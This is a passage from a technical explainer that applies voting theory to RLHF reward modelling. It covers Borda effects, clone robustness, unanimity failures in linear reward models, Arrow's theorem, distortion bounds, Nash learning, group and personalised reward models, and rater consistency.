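The Copeland rule also gives no winner when majority preferences form a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the standard case of three people who rank three colours, from best to worst, as follows: red, blue, green; green, red, blue; and blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two blue to green, and two green to red. Each colour wins one majority contest and has an average win rate of one half, so Copeland and Borda both produce a tie. A trained network will probably give one colour a slightly higher score by accident, and optimising the policy can turn that accidental difference into a clear preference.

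### The sampling of responses helps decide the winner

In the example, the comparisons with C determine whether A or B scores higher, even though no rater likes C best and every rater prefers B to C. B beats C by a wider margin than A does, so these comparisons raise B's score more than A's.

Suppose the developer draws responses at random, as in the proof. If $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$ are their shares of the draws, then

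$$\mathrm{Borda}(B)-\mathrm{Borda}(A)=-0.1\,q_A-0.1\,q_B+0.4\,q_C=0.5\,q_C-0.1$$

B therefore outscores A only when C makes up more than 20% of the draws. If A, B and C are drawn equally often, C makes up 33% and B scores higher. If C makes up 10%, A scores higher, even though no rater has changed their mind.

The sampled responses usually come from a language model, so how often that model writes a mediocre answer affects how two better answers are ranked. Training then changes how often it does so. Suppose the three responses are equally likely at first, and the developer trains the policy on the original scores with $\beta=1$. The new policy produces C about 11% of the time. If the developer then collects new comparisons of its responses, A ranks above B, the reverse of the first round, even though the raters and their opinions are the same.

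Near-duplicates have the same effect, and language models produce many of them. Suppose the model writes A in four wordings, and the developer samples the six resulting responses equally often. C's share drops from a third to a sixth, and A overtakes B. Four wordings of B would also put A ahead, because they too make C rarer, while extra wordings of C would favor B. Exact copies are easy to find and merge, but as Halpern and colleagues point out, paraphrases and reordered explanations are much harder to catch.

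Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a repair meant to be robust to approximate clones, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training is not. They note that datasets can become unbalanced through deliberate manipulation as well as accidental repetition. As Halpern and colleagues state the definition of this robustness, when a response close enough to an existing one is added, the two must get nearly the same score and all other scores must stay nearly unchanged.

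Their method gives every response a weight according to how unusual it is. Imagine each possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. Pick a point in that space at random and find the nearest response in the dataset. The weight $w(y)$ is the chance that this nearest response is $y$. The weighted loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses and adds a penalty on large scores:

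$$\mathcal{L}^{w}(r)=-\sum_{y\neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If A, B and C each cover a third of the space and A appears in four nearly identical wordings, those wordings share A's weight of one third. C keeps its weight of one third, and B stays ahead. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust as long as raters' preferences don't change abruptly between similar responses.

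The proof of the Borda theorem also works for this loss, with the weights in place of the drawing frequencies, so the choice between A and B still depends on C after the repair. C's influence now depends on how much of the space it covers instead of how often a model wrote it, and A wins if C covers less than 20% of the space. Somebody still has to decide which responses count as close, and raters don't influence that decision either. The repair is probably an improvement anyway, because a developer can inspect and defend a measure of similarity more easily than an accident of sampling.

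### How a reward model can overrule unanimous raters

So far, we have assumed that each response's score can be set independently. In a real reward model, one network computes all the scores, so adjusting one can change others. As a result, the model can fail to score one response above another even when every rater prefers it, whereas a fit with independent scores always ranks the preferred response higher.

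*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the network describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. The paper assumes that each rater also judges responses by a weighted sum of these features, with their own weights. Even then, the best-fitting score can rank one response above another when every rater prefers the other.

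Their counterexample has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The responses are $a$, with detail 2 and warmth 1; $b$, with detail 1 and warmth 1; and $c$, which has neither. One group of raters values detail and warmth equally, so it ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$. The other group dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth, so it ranks them $c$, $b$, $a$. We'll assume the first group makes up 60% of the raters.

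Raters now split 60 to 40 on every pair, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, at about 0.54 for $a$, 0.27 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. Detail alone reproduces these scores, since its values are also evenly spaced, at 2, 1 and 0. The fit therefore gives detail a weight of 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero.

Next, we add a near-copy of each response. The copy of $c$ has slightly less detail and slightly more warmth, with changes of, say, −0.001 and 0.002. The first group prefers the copy because the gain in warmth outweighs the loss of detail, and the second group prefers it because it has less detail. The copies are so close to the originals that the new comparisons barely change the best weights, and the copy of $c$ still loses points for its missing detail. The model scores it below $c$, even though every rater prefers the copy.

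This happens because the model uses the same pair of weights for every comparison. The unanimous comparison is between two almost identical responses, so getting it wrong barely increases the loss. Giving warmth enough weight to correct the error would worsen the fit on the disputed comparisons, which are between very different responses and affect the total loss far more. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or that involve large differences in features.

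Changing the loss doesn't help, because Ge and colleagues prove the result for a wide class of convex losses that includes Bradley-Terry. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong value in the proof but say it can be corrected. Using majority labels doesn't help either, because any rule that uses only majority verdicts and outputs a weighted sum of features must sometimes contradict a preference that all raters share.

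For a fixed set of responses, a model flexible enough to score each response freely satisfies unanimity again. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree, and small neural networks with one hidden layer, still violate unanimity on some larger set. A polynomial of degree 2 fails on a set of 8 responses, and one of degree 10 on a set of 112. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the architecture of current language models, but they haven't proved it.

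These are all existence proofs, so they give little evidence of how often trained reward models overrule unanimous raters. In the detail and warmth example, the wrongly ordered scores differ by less than 0.0003, which would hardly affect a policy. The linear analysis also assumes fixed features, while real reward models usually adjust theirs during training. Still, the proofs show that a restricted fit can overrule a unanimous group, which an unrestricted fit can't do. All reward models in use are restricted, so developers lack a guarantee they might have assumed they had.

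### Can better data restore unanimity?

Hollender and Kraiczy respond by changing the comparisons and keeping the loss. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other in the space of features. The arrow's direction determines which raters approve of the change, and its length determines how strongly the comparison affects the fit. In the detail and warmth example, the unanimous comparison had a very short arrow, so it had almost no influence.

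They prove that if all arrows have the same length and point in all directions equally often, the best weighted sum of features respects every unanimous preference, including preferences between responses that aren't in the data. The proof also assumes that at least two raters have different tastes. If the lengths vary, the best sum can still violate a unanimous preference even when the directions are evenly covered. The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each arrow before computing the loss, but covering the directions evenly is much harder. They suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions and collecting more data where there are none, but they leave the design of such a method to future work.

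Their theorem applies only to reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features, and it doesn't restore majority rule, which can fail even with perfectly even data. They doubt that majority rule is desirable in this setting. If the raters hold two views, majority rule requires the model to adopt one view entirely at 51% support and abandon it entirely at 49%, whereas a developer might prefer a compromise.

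Ge and colleagues designed a rule for weighted sums that satisfies both unanimity and majority rule. It fills the ranking one place at a time. For each place, it tries responses in order of their majority wins and accepts the first one that some weighted sum can put there without violating a unanimous preference. The rule requires that some weighted sum represent each rater's full ranking, which is a strong requirement for human preferences.

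Nasipuri and colleagues drop that requirement. They add a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores match every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles among them allow. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a new response is scored by the weighted sum alone. They therefore developed a second version that penalises the weighted sum itself for comparisons it gets wrong. On a dataset with labels from individual raters, this version reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by about 16% compared with a linear Bradley-Terry model. Most violations remained, but some may be unavoidable for any weighted sum.

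Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of raters rarely agree perfectly, but they suggest that their results can also apply to methods that judge responses by written principles, with each principle taking the place of a rater. When there are only a few principles, one response is often better on all of them. A reward model could still prefer the other response, even if it is both less helpful and more toxic.

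### Arrow's theorem

Papers that apply voting theory to RLHF often mention a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that turn any collection of individual rankings of three or more options into a single collective ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
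- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No individual's ranking always prevails, whatever the others think.

An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit produces a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence. In the example, A beats B 60 to 40 when the data include only those two options. Adding C puts B ahead, although no rater has changed their view of A and B. Majority labels avoid this in the example but not in general. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each option wins one contest and all three tie, but removing any one leaves a clear winner between the other two.

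The theorem means that a developer won't find a ranking rule without any such flaw, but some flawed rules can still be better than others. Two rules can both violate independence while one does so far more often, or in ways that are easier to exploit. The theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible set of rankings. If raters' opinions follow a restricted pattern, such as everyone having an ideal length and preferring answers closer to it, majority rule can satisfy all three conditions. The theorem covers only rules that turn rankings into a ranking, so methods that measure strength of preference or choose among responses at random need a separate analysis.

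Two results that might be credited to Arrow's theorem don't depend on it. Dong and colleagues cite the theorem when they explain that no single score can agree with a cycle of majority preferences, but that follows from arithmetic alone. Arrow's theorem is about rules that must produce a ranking even when majorities form a cycle. It also doesn't explain the failures of unanimity that Ge and colleagues found. Those come from the limited form of the reward model, and they disappear for the same raters' preferences once every response can have its own score.

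### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the differences between elections and reward modelling. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. Raters see a few samples from an unlimited set of possible responses, and any two raters may have judged entirely different ones. An election chooses one or a few winners, while a reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig say that training has to both combine preferences and generalise them, and they think researchers have concentrated almost exclusively on generalising.

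Some standards for elections therefore have no obvious counterpart. It matters little whether a rule can produce ties or always picks a majority's first choice, because the output is a set of scores and choosing a winner is no longer the main aim. Dai and Fleisig also consider strategic voting less pressing, because one rater's influence is spread across a vast number of possible responses. They cite research on simpler classifiers in which about 10% of raters had to coordinate to change the result substantially. Strategic voting may be less of a concern when individuals act alone, but the example with C suggests that anyone who can influence which responses are compared has an easier way to change the outcome.

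Other standards carry over after some rewriting. Dai and Fleisig define unanimity over responses and raters that may not appear in the training data, and they count only preferences above a minimum strength. With such a threshold, the tiny error in the detail and warmth example would not count as a violation. Their version of the Condorcet condition, which they describe as capturing majority preference, is less convincing. It requires a response to score higher when raters' average utility for it is higher, but an average can go against a majority. If 60% of raters prefer A to B by one unit and 40% prefer B by three units, B has the higher average utility. The condition therefore depends on how strongly raters prefer each response, not just on how many prefer it, so comparisons can't directly check whether it is met.

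The comparison with voting also fails because the Bradley-Terry loss gives one vote to each comparison rather than to each person. A rater who judges 5,000 pairs therefore has ten times the influence of one who judges 500. Raters also usually apply a developer's written instructions to answers meant for other people, whereas voters choose on their own behalf, so the "electorate" in these theorems isn't the public that will use the model.

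## What do comparisons fail to reveal, and do other methods do better?

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer $y'$ by 4 units. On average, raters are better off with $y'$, by $0.4\times 4-0.6\times 2=0.4$ units. But suppose each rater chooses with logistic probabilities based on their own utilities. The share of votes for $y$ is then

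$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)\approx 0.6\times 0.881+0.4\times 0.018\approx 0.536$$

So $y$ wins with 53.6% of the votes. Raters in the second group care twice as much as those in the first, but they vote for their favourite only ten percentage points more often (98% of the time, compared with 88%).

A very different population, in which every rater preferred $y$ by 0.14 units, would also give $y$ 53.6% of the votes, but there $y$ would be the better response for everybody. A developer can't tell the two populations apart from the votes alone, however many there are. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever the curve linking utility differences to choice probabilities isn't a straight line.

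A developer may also care about how evenly utility is spread. In an example from the same survey, $y$ gives every rater a utility of 2, while $y'$ gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to leave nobody badly off would choose $y$. The votes split 50 to 50. With one comparison per rater, they would split the same way if every rater were indifferent or if the two halves disagreed much more strongly.

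The comparisons never contained the missing information, so the Bradley-Terry loss isn't the cause. A developer can look for a method that loses less information from the same data, or collect more informative data.

### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. They give each rater a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and a rater with utilities $u$ chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(z)))$, where $\eta$ measures how sharply raters' choices follow their utilities. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. The best possible distortion is 1, and a distortion of 2 means that for some population the method delivers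 only half of the achievable average utility.

Their first result applies to every method. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The response with the highest Bradley-Terry score, which is the Borda winner, has a worse guarantee. Its distortion grows at least in proportion to $\eta$, and it is never more than $D(\eta)^2$, which grows as the square of $\eta$. Nobody has yet closed the gap between these two bounds.

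| Sharpness $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for the Bradley-Terry winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because their votes carry less information about how strong their preferences are. When raters waver, a strong preference produces a more lopsided vote than a weak one. Very reliable raters choose the response they prefer almost every time, even if they barely prefer it.

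In the population behind the lower bound, comparisons fail to reveal which response has the highest average utility. Let $\eta=5$, and suppose 2.5% of raters have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for the others. The remaining 97.5% have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so every pair splits 50 to 50, and no method can find the special response from these comparisons except by luck. Yet its average utility is about 0.025, compared with less than 0.01 for any other response, a ratio of 2.53.

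The absolute loss in this example is tiny. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, which comparisons can't determine. If every response gave every rater an extra 0.5, nobody's choices would change, but the ratio would fall to about 1.03. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much a real group of users will lose.

RLHF's guarantee becomes much worse once the policy has to stay close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. For example, with $\eta=10$ in their construction, suppose one rater in 2,500 has a utility of 1 for response $b$ and 0 for $a$ and $c$, while all the others have a utility of 1 for $c$, 0.1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ wins slightly more often (0.045% of the time, compared with 0.032% for $a$)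 because a few raters strongly prefer it. If $c$ appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, $b$ scores higher than $a$ because of these rare wins.

This does no harm if the policy can produce $c$. But if the reference model almost never produces $c$, and the limit on KL divergence keeps it rare, RLHF trains the policy to produce $b$ rather than $a$, even though $b$ has 1/250 of the average utility of $a$.

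The example depends on comparisons that look nothing like the reference model's own output. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab, who also worked on the original result, studied how much this mismatch matters in a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reports that RLHF is nearly as useful on average as the best possible model when the compared responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's output, and that the loss stays moderate unless the two distributions differ greatly. The general lower bound still holds, so "nearly" presumably means close to that bound. Since developers often collect comparisons of the fine-tuned model's own responses, the exponential result probably applies more to reusing old or borrowed comparisons than to ordinary RLHF.

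Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. Visitors bring different tasks, so the top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues prove that for some uneven ways of pairing models, there is no limit to how much less useful the top-ranked model could be, on average, than the best one.

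### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A reward model must rank responses even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose ten raters rank three responses. Three rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; three rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them C, B, A. Six of the ten prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and seven prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison ranks C first because C has the highest average win rate, at 55%, even though most raters prefer B to C.

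An alternative is to pick a response at random, using carefully chosen probabilities. Voting theorists call a set of such probabilities a lottery. To compare two lotteries, we draw one response from each and ask a random rater which they prefer. A maximal lottery is one that wins at least half of these comparisons against every other lottery.

To find it, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three responses. The margin of a contest is the share of raters who prefer one response minus the share who prefer the other, so A leads B by 0.2, B leads C by 0.2 and C leads A by 0.4. No single response may have a positive average margin against the lottery:

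$$0.2b-0.4c\le 0,\qquad 0.2c-0.2a\le 0,\qquad 0.4a-0.2b\le 0$$

These conditions require $b\le 2c$, $c\le a$ and $2a\le b$, so $a=c$ and $b=2a$. The maximal lottery therefore gives A 25%, B 50% and C 25%.

C has the best average record but gets only a quarter of the probability, while B gets half because it beats C. Without the tenth rater, all three margins would be equal and each response would get a third. Adding the tenth rater, who ranks C first, therefore lowers C's share from a third to a quarter. Maximal lotteries have good theoretical properties, but this result would be hard to explain to that rater.

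Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this idea into a training method. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Because it judges pairs, it can represent a cycle. The policy then plays a game against another policy:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

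Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no KL penalty, this solution is the maximal lottery.

In training, the policy and an opponent each write a response, and the policy's reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely the policy's response is to be the better one. In one version, Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. In another, Nash-EMA, it uses a moving average of the policy's past parameters. The developer can add a KL penalty, as in RLHF.

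Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, $D(\eta)$, whatever the reference model and however tight the KL limit. The proof starts from a bound on votes. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility of a policy and let $\ell=(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$. For any two policies,

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\left(\tfrac14\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi')\right)$$

The number $1/4$ is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. The Nash policy wins at least half its contests against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility, $U^{*}$. The left side is therefore at least zero, so $U^{*}/U(\pi)\le 1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(\eta)$. The proof for the Bradley-Terry winner compares that response with the sampled responses instead of directly with the best one, so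 it has to use the bound twice, which squares the factor.

Brandl and Brandt (2020) also proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to random choice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite this result and argue that Nash learning inherits these advantages. In their controlled experiments, Nash learning followed majorities and ignored irrelevant alternatives more reliably than standard RLHF.

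The practical evidence is more limited. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, using another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Results from a single judge can show that the training works, but not that a divided public is happier with the result.

Nash learning also doesn't recover strength of preference. In the example at the start of this section, it would always produce $y$ because $y$ wins the vote, although $y'$ has the higher average utility. Whenever one response beats all others by majority, the lottery gives it all the probability, even if 49% of raters prefer another response. Exact copies of a response don't affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however close they are. Another drawback is that users may get different answers to the same question on different days.

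The training method needs only the share of people who prefer one response to another. Individual raters could change their minds, or even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as long as those shares stay the same. But the distortion guarantee assumes that each rater's choices reflect a fixed set of utilities. If they don't, the method still finds a policy that wins votes, but nobody has shown that such a policy makes anyone better off.

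### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the reward model but has it predict a spread of scores for each response. A simple version gives a response $y$ a mean $m(y)$ and a variance $v(y)$. If we picture each score as a draw from a bell curve, the chance that $y$ beats $z$ is

$$P(y\succ z)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(y)-m(z)}{\sqrt{v(y)+v(z)}}\right)$$

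where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer fits the means and variances to the recorded choices, just as the Bradley-Terry loss fits single scores.

Suppose two responses have a mean of 1, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other has a standard deviation of 3. Raters compare each with a weak response (mean −1) and a strong one (mean 3), both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first response beats the weak one 99.8% of the time and the strong one 0.2% of the time. The second beats them 74% and 26% of the time. Both responses win half their comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives them the same score if the pairs are equally frequent. A model that includes variances can represent the difference and mark the second response as divisive.

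A developer could use this to avoid divisive responses, for instance by rewarding the policy for a response's 10th percentile instead of its mean. The first response would then score 0.36 and the second −2.84. In doing this, the developer chooses how much risk to take with people's reactions, and strengthens the preference for bland answers that critics already see in the Borda rule.

The spread doesn't show who dislikes the response. The formula treats the two draws as independent, so it can't represent cases where the people who dislike one answer are the ones who like another. Like a single score, the spread also can't show whether raters disagree with each other or individual raters waver. A developer who reads a wide spread as disagreement is therefore assuming that each rater's preferences are stable, although the method can run without that assumption.

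### Protecting groups

If a developer knows which group each rater belongs to, it can fit a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$ and train a policy for the group that does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, is named after this objective. Gölz and colleagues cite it for the argument that RLHF may follow a majority group and ignore a minority. Halpern and colleagues explain that methods with several reward models usually sort raters by demographics or patterns in their choices.

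In the opening example, suppose $y$ is worth 2 to the first group and 0 to the second, while $y'$ is worth 0 and 4. A policy that produces $y$ two thirds of the time gives each group an average of 1.33, and no other mixture gives the worse-off group more. Always producing $y'$ would raise the overall average from 1.33 to 1.6 but leave the first group with 0.

Group size doesn't affect this calculation. If the second group made up 4% of raters instead of 40%, the policy would be the same, even though always producing $y$ would give an overall average of 1.92. A very small group with unusual tastes could therefore lower the quality of answers for nearly everyone, but only if someone had counted it as a group.

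The objective also requires scores that are comparable between groups, and Bradley-Terry scores aren't. Adding 1 to both of the second group's scores leaves all its predicted choices unchanged, but the max-min policy then produces $y$ five sixths of the time instead of two thirds. Developers can't tell from the data which version is right. They can fix the zero point by convention, for example by giving the reference model's responses an average score of zero for each group, but the convention then partly determines which group counts as worst off.

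Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure each group against its own best achievable result, which avoids comparing groups. They also let the policy give different people different answers. In one example, half the users get a utility of 1 from the first of two responses and 0 from the second, and for the other half these utilities are reversed. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that chooses responses based on the user's type can reach 1.

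This is simple when each person belongs to one group. But a user might be a nurse, over 60 and a native Spanish speaker, and can receive only one answer at a time. A separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, most of them with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps one lottery per group, combines the lotteries for the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison. They prove that, with enough data, the guarantee $D(\eta)$ holds for every group simultaneously. A group whose members mostly share a favourite response gets a distortion close to 1, provided the KL limit lets the policy produce that response.

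They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied people would be. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The ratings came from real people, but the comparisons were simulated from the same model that the theory assumes, and four coffees are much easier to cover than the possible answers to a prompt. A second study used six answers to one question, but a language model generated the ratings.

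The amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. A group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%, because the algorithm learns about a group mainly from its own members. Choosing pairs according to the current policy, instead of uniformly at random, reduces the number of comparisons needed by up to a factor of three when there are six answers. The developer must also define the groups in advance and know each user's membership, in training and in use.

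Halpern and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need groups, which comes from another paper by some of the same researchers. It fits a small set of weighted reward models whose combined choices match the observed votes. If 60% of raters choose A over B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer A. A system can then sample from the corresponding policies, show several answers side by side, or let users pick the policy that suits them. Sampling would produce A in roughly 60% of answers, whereas the maximal lottery would always produce A.

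All these methods assume that preferences persist, whether those of groups or of individual raters. A reward model for a group relies on the group's average choices staying the same between training and use, and errors by individual members may cancel out. Sorting raters by their choices is riskier because a rater whose answers vary from day to day may end up in different groups.

### A reward model for each person

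In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that an averaged reward serves a user who doesn't exist. Some people want a short definition and others want worked examples, and both are right about what helps them. She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning people with minority tastes get better answers and nobody else gets worse ones.

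Nobody can fit a full reward model to the few choices that one person makes, so most methods share what they learn between users. One common design gives every user the same small set of reward functions, $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and learns only how much weight each user puts on them:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,r_k(x,y)$$

If one function measures brevity and another measures technical depth, a few comparisons may be enough to estimate user $i$'s weights. Other systems learn a list of numbers that represents the user, or a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the language model. The simplest systems add the user's stated preferences and past conversations to the prompt without changing any parameters. Gârbacea reports that personalised models outperform ordinary ones by 15% to 30% on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. That figure covers personalised models in general, so it doesn't show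 how much a personalised reward model adds.

Personalisation removes the need to aggregate only where one person's answer affects nobody else. It works well for length and tone, but it doesn't settle whether a model should help someone write a threatening letter, because the letter also affects the recipient. Gârbacea recognises this and proposes personalisation within safety limits that apply to everyone. People disagree about those limits too, so somebody still has to combine their views. She also lists filter bubbles, fixed values and psychological manipulation among the risks, but considers them manageable. Halpern and colleagues mention calls to limit personalisation because it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

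Of all the alternatives, personalised reward models rely most on stable preferences, because they have so few choices from each person. Suppose every user prefers short answers but picks one only 70% of the time. A model fitted to a thousand users will find the preference easily. Estimating each user's preference separately from five comparisons will get it backwards for about 16% of users. Sharing information between users reduces this error, but it does so by pulling the estimates for unusual users towards the average, which personalisation was meant to avoid.

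Gârbacea points out that a user's preferences shift with expertise, urgency and emotional state. She wants systems that keep updating, and says a key challenge is distinguishing stable preferences from passing noise. A system has to update quickly enough to catch real changes, but not so quickly that it follows moods. The right speed depends on how stable people's preferences are, which standard training data don't show.

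### Asking richer questions

The methods discussed so far mostly use standard comparisons, sometimes with information about who made them. Halpern and colleagues also survey work that changes what raters provide, and some small changes add a lot of information.

The simplest alternative is to ask each rater for two comparisons and record which choices came from the same person. Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters care about length, and shows each rater a short and a long answer to each of two prompts. If the raters are indifferent to length, about half of them choose the same length both times. If they form two equal groups with strong opposite tastes, nearly all of them do. The total votes split evenly in both cases, but the paired choices distinguish the two populations. Under mild conditions on how utilities depend on features such as length, two comparisons per rater are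 enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes. The developer can then choose any objective, including one that protects people who would otherwise do badly.

Two comparisons per rater can help even with the population behind the lower bound on distortion, where 2.5% of raters cared strongly about one response. Gölz and colleagues observe that an elaborate rule could identify that response from the links between a rater's answers. If a rater's errors are independent, the response beats two different rivals in 25.6% of cases, compared with 25% for any other response against two ordinary rivals. A developer would need tens of thousands of raters to detect such a small difference reliably.

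A rater can also choose the best of three responses. Suppose half the raters love response A and the other half hate it, while nobody has a preference between B and C. Every pairwise vote splits evenly, as it would if all raters were indifferent. But when all three responses appear together, the raters who love A choose it and the rest divide between B and C, so A gets half of the choices instead of the third it would get from indifferent raters. Halpern and colleagues report that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) proved that best-of-three choices identify the distribution of utilities almost completely under suitable conditions. Each choice takes more work, though, because the rater has to read a third response.

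Software can record response times without any extra effort from raters. People often decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, so the 40% in the opening example might answer faster than the 60% and reveal that they care more. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by Echenique, Fallah and co-authors that use response times this way. Times also depend on the length of the answers, the rater's reading speed and interruptions, and raters paid per comparison have a reason to hurry. A developer would have to correct for all of these before treating a fast answer as a strong preference.

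Richer questions come closest to recovering what single comparisons leave out, but they require a rater's preferences to stay stable at least while the rater answers them. Two comparisons a minute apart are a weak test of this stability, because the same temporary influence may affect both answers. If a rater is in a hurry and picks the shorter answer both times, this will count as a strong preference for short answers in the analysis, even if the same rater would pick the long ones the next day.

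## Do raters give the same answer twice?

The 70 to 30 vote in the earlier example could come from raters who waver or from raters who disagree with each other, and only asking the same raters again can distinguish the two. Test-retest reliability is the extent to which a person gives the same answer to the same item later. Most preference datasets contain no repeated questions, so at best they can be used to measure how often different raters agree.

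### What agreement between raters can show

The two kinds of agreement are related. Suppose a rater picks response A over B with probability $\theta$, which may differ from rater to rater and averages $p$ over the whole group. As before, two different raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, while one rater who answers twice gives the same answer with probability $\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2$. Averaging this over all raters and subtracting gives

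$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2\big]-\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Raters agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, provided their leanings stay the same and their earlier answer doesn't influence the later one. This is because the gap between the two rates is proportional to the variance in leanings across raters, which can't be negative. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so under those conditions they would repeat between 72.6% of their choices, if they all have the same leanings but waver, and 100%, if each rater's views are settled. If people also change their minds from week to week, the figure could be below 72.6%.

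### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly correlated, and many people seemed to have answered more or less at random. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, summarises Converse's findings and later research on why people without an opinion answer anyway. Some want to be cooperative, and others don't want to look ignorant.

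A changed answer can have causes other than a non-attitude. The person may have learned something in the meantime, in which case answers a week apart should match better than answers a year apart, whereas random answers match equally badly at any interval. The person may also have a weak but real leaning toward A and choose it three times out of four. Or they may have a constructed preference, one they formed when asked from whatever considerations came to mind, and different considerations came to mind the next time.

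Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a reward model can reasonably learn from someone who picks A 75% of the time, and that many comparisons of two concrete answers probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. But they worry that developers have no way of telling these cases from non-attitudes, which they expect to be common when raters judge unfamiliar or value-laden material.

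### Identical replies in PRISM

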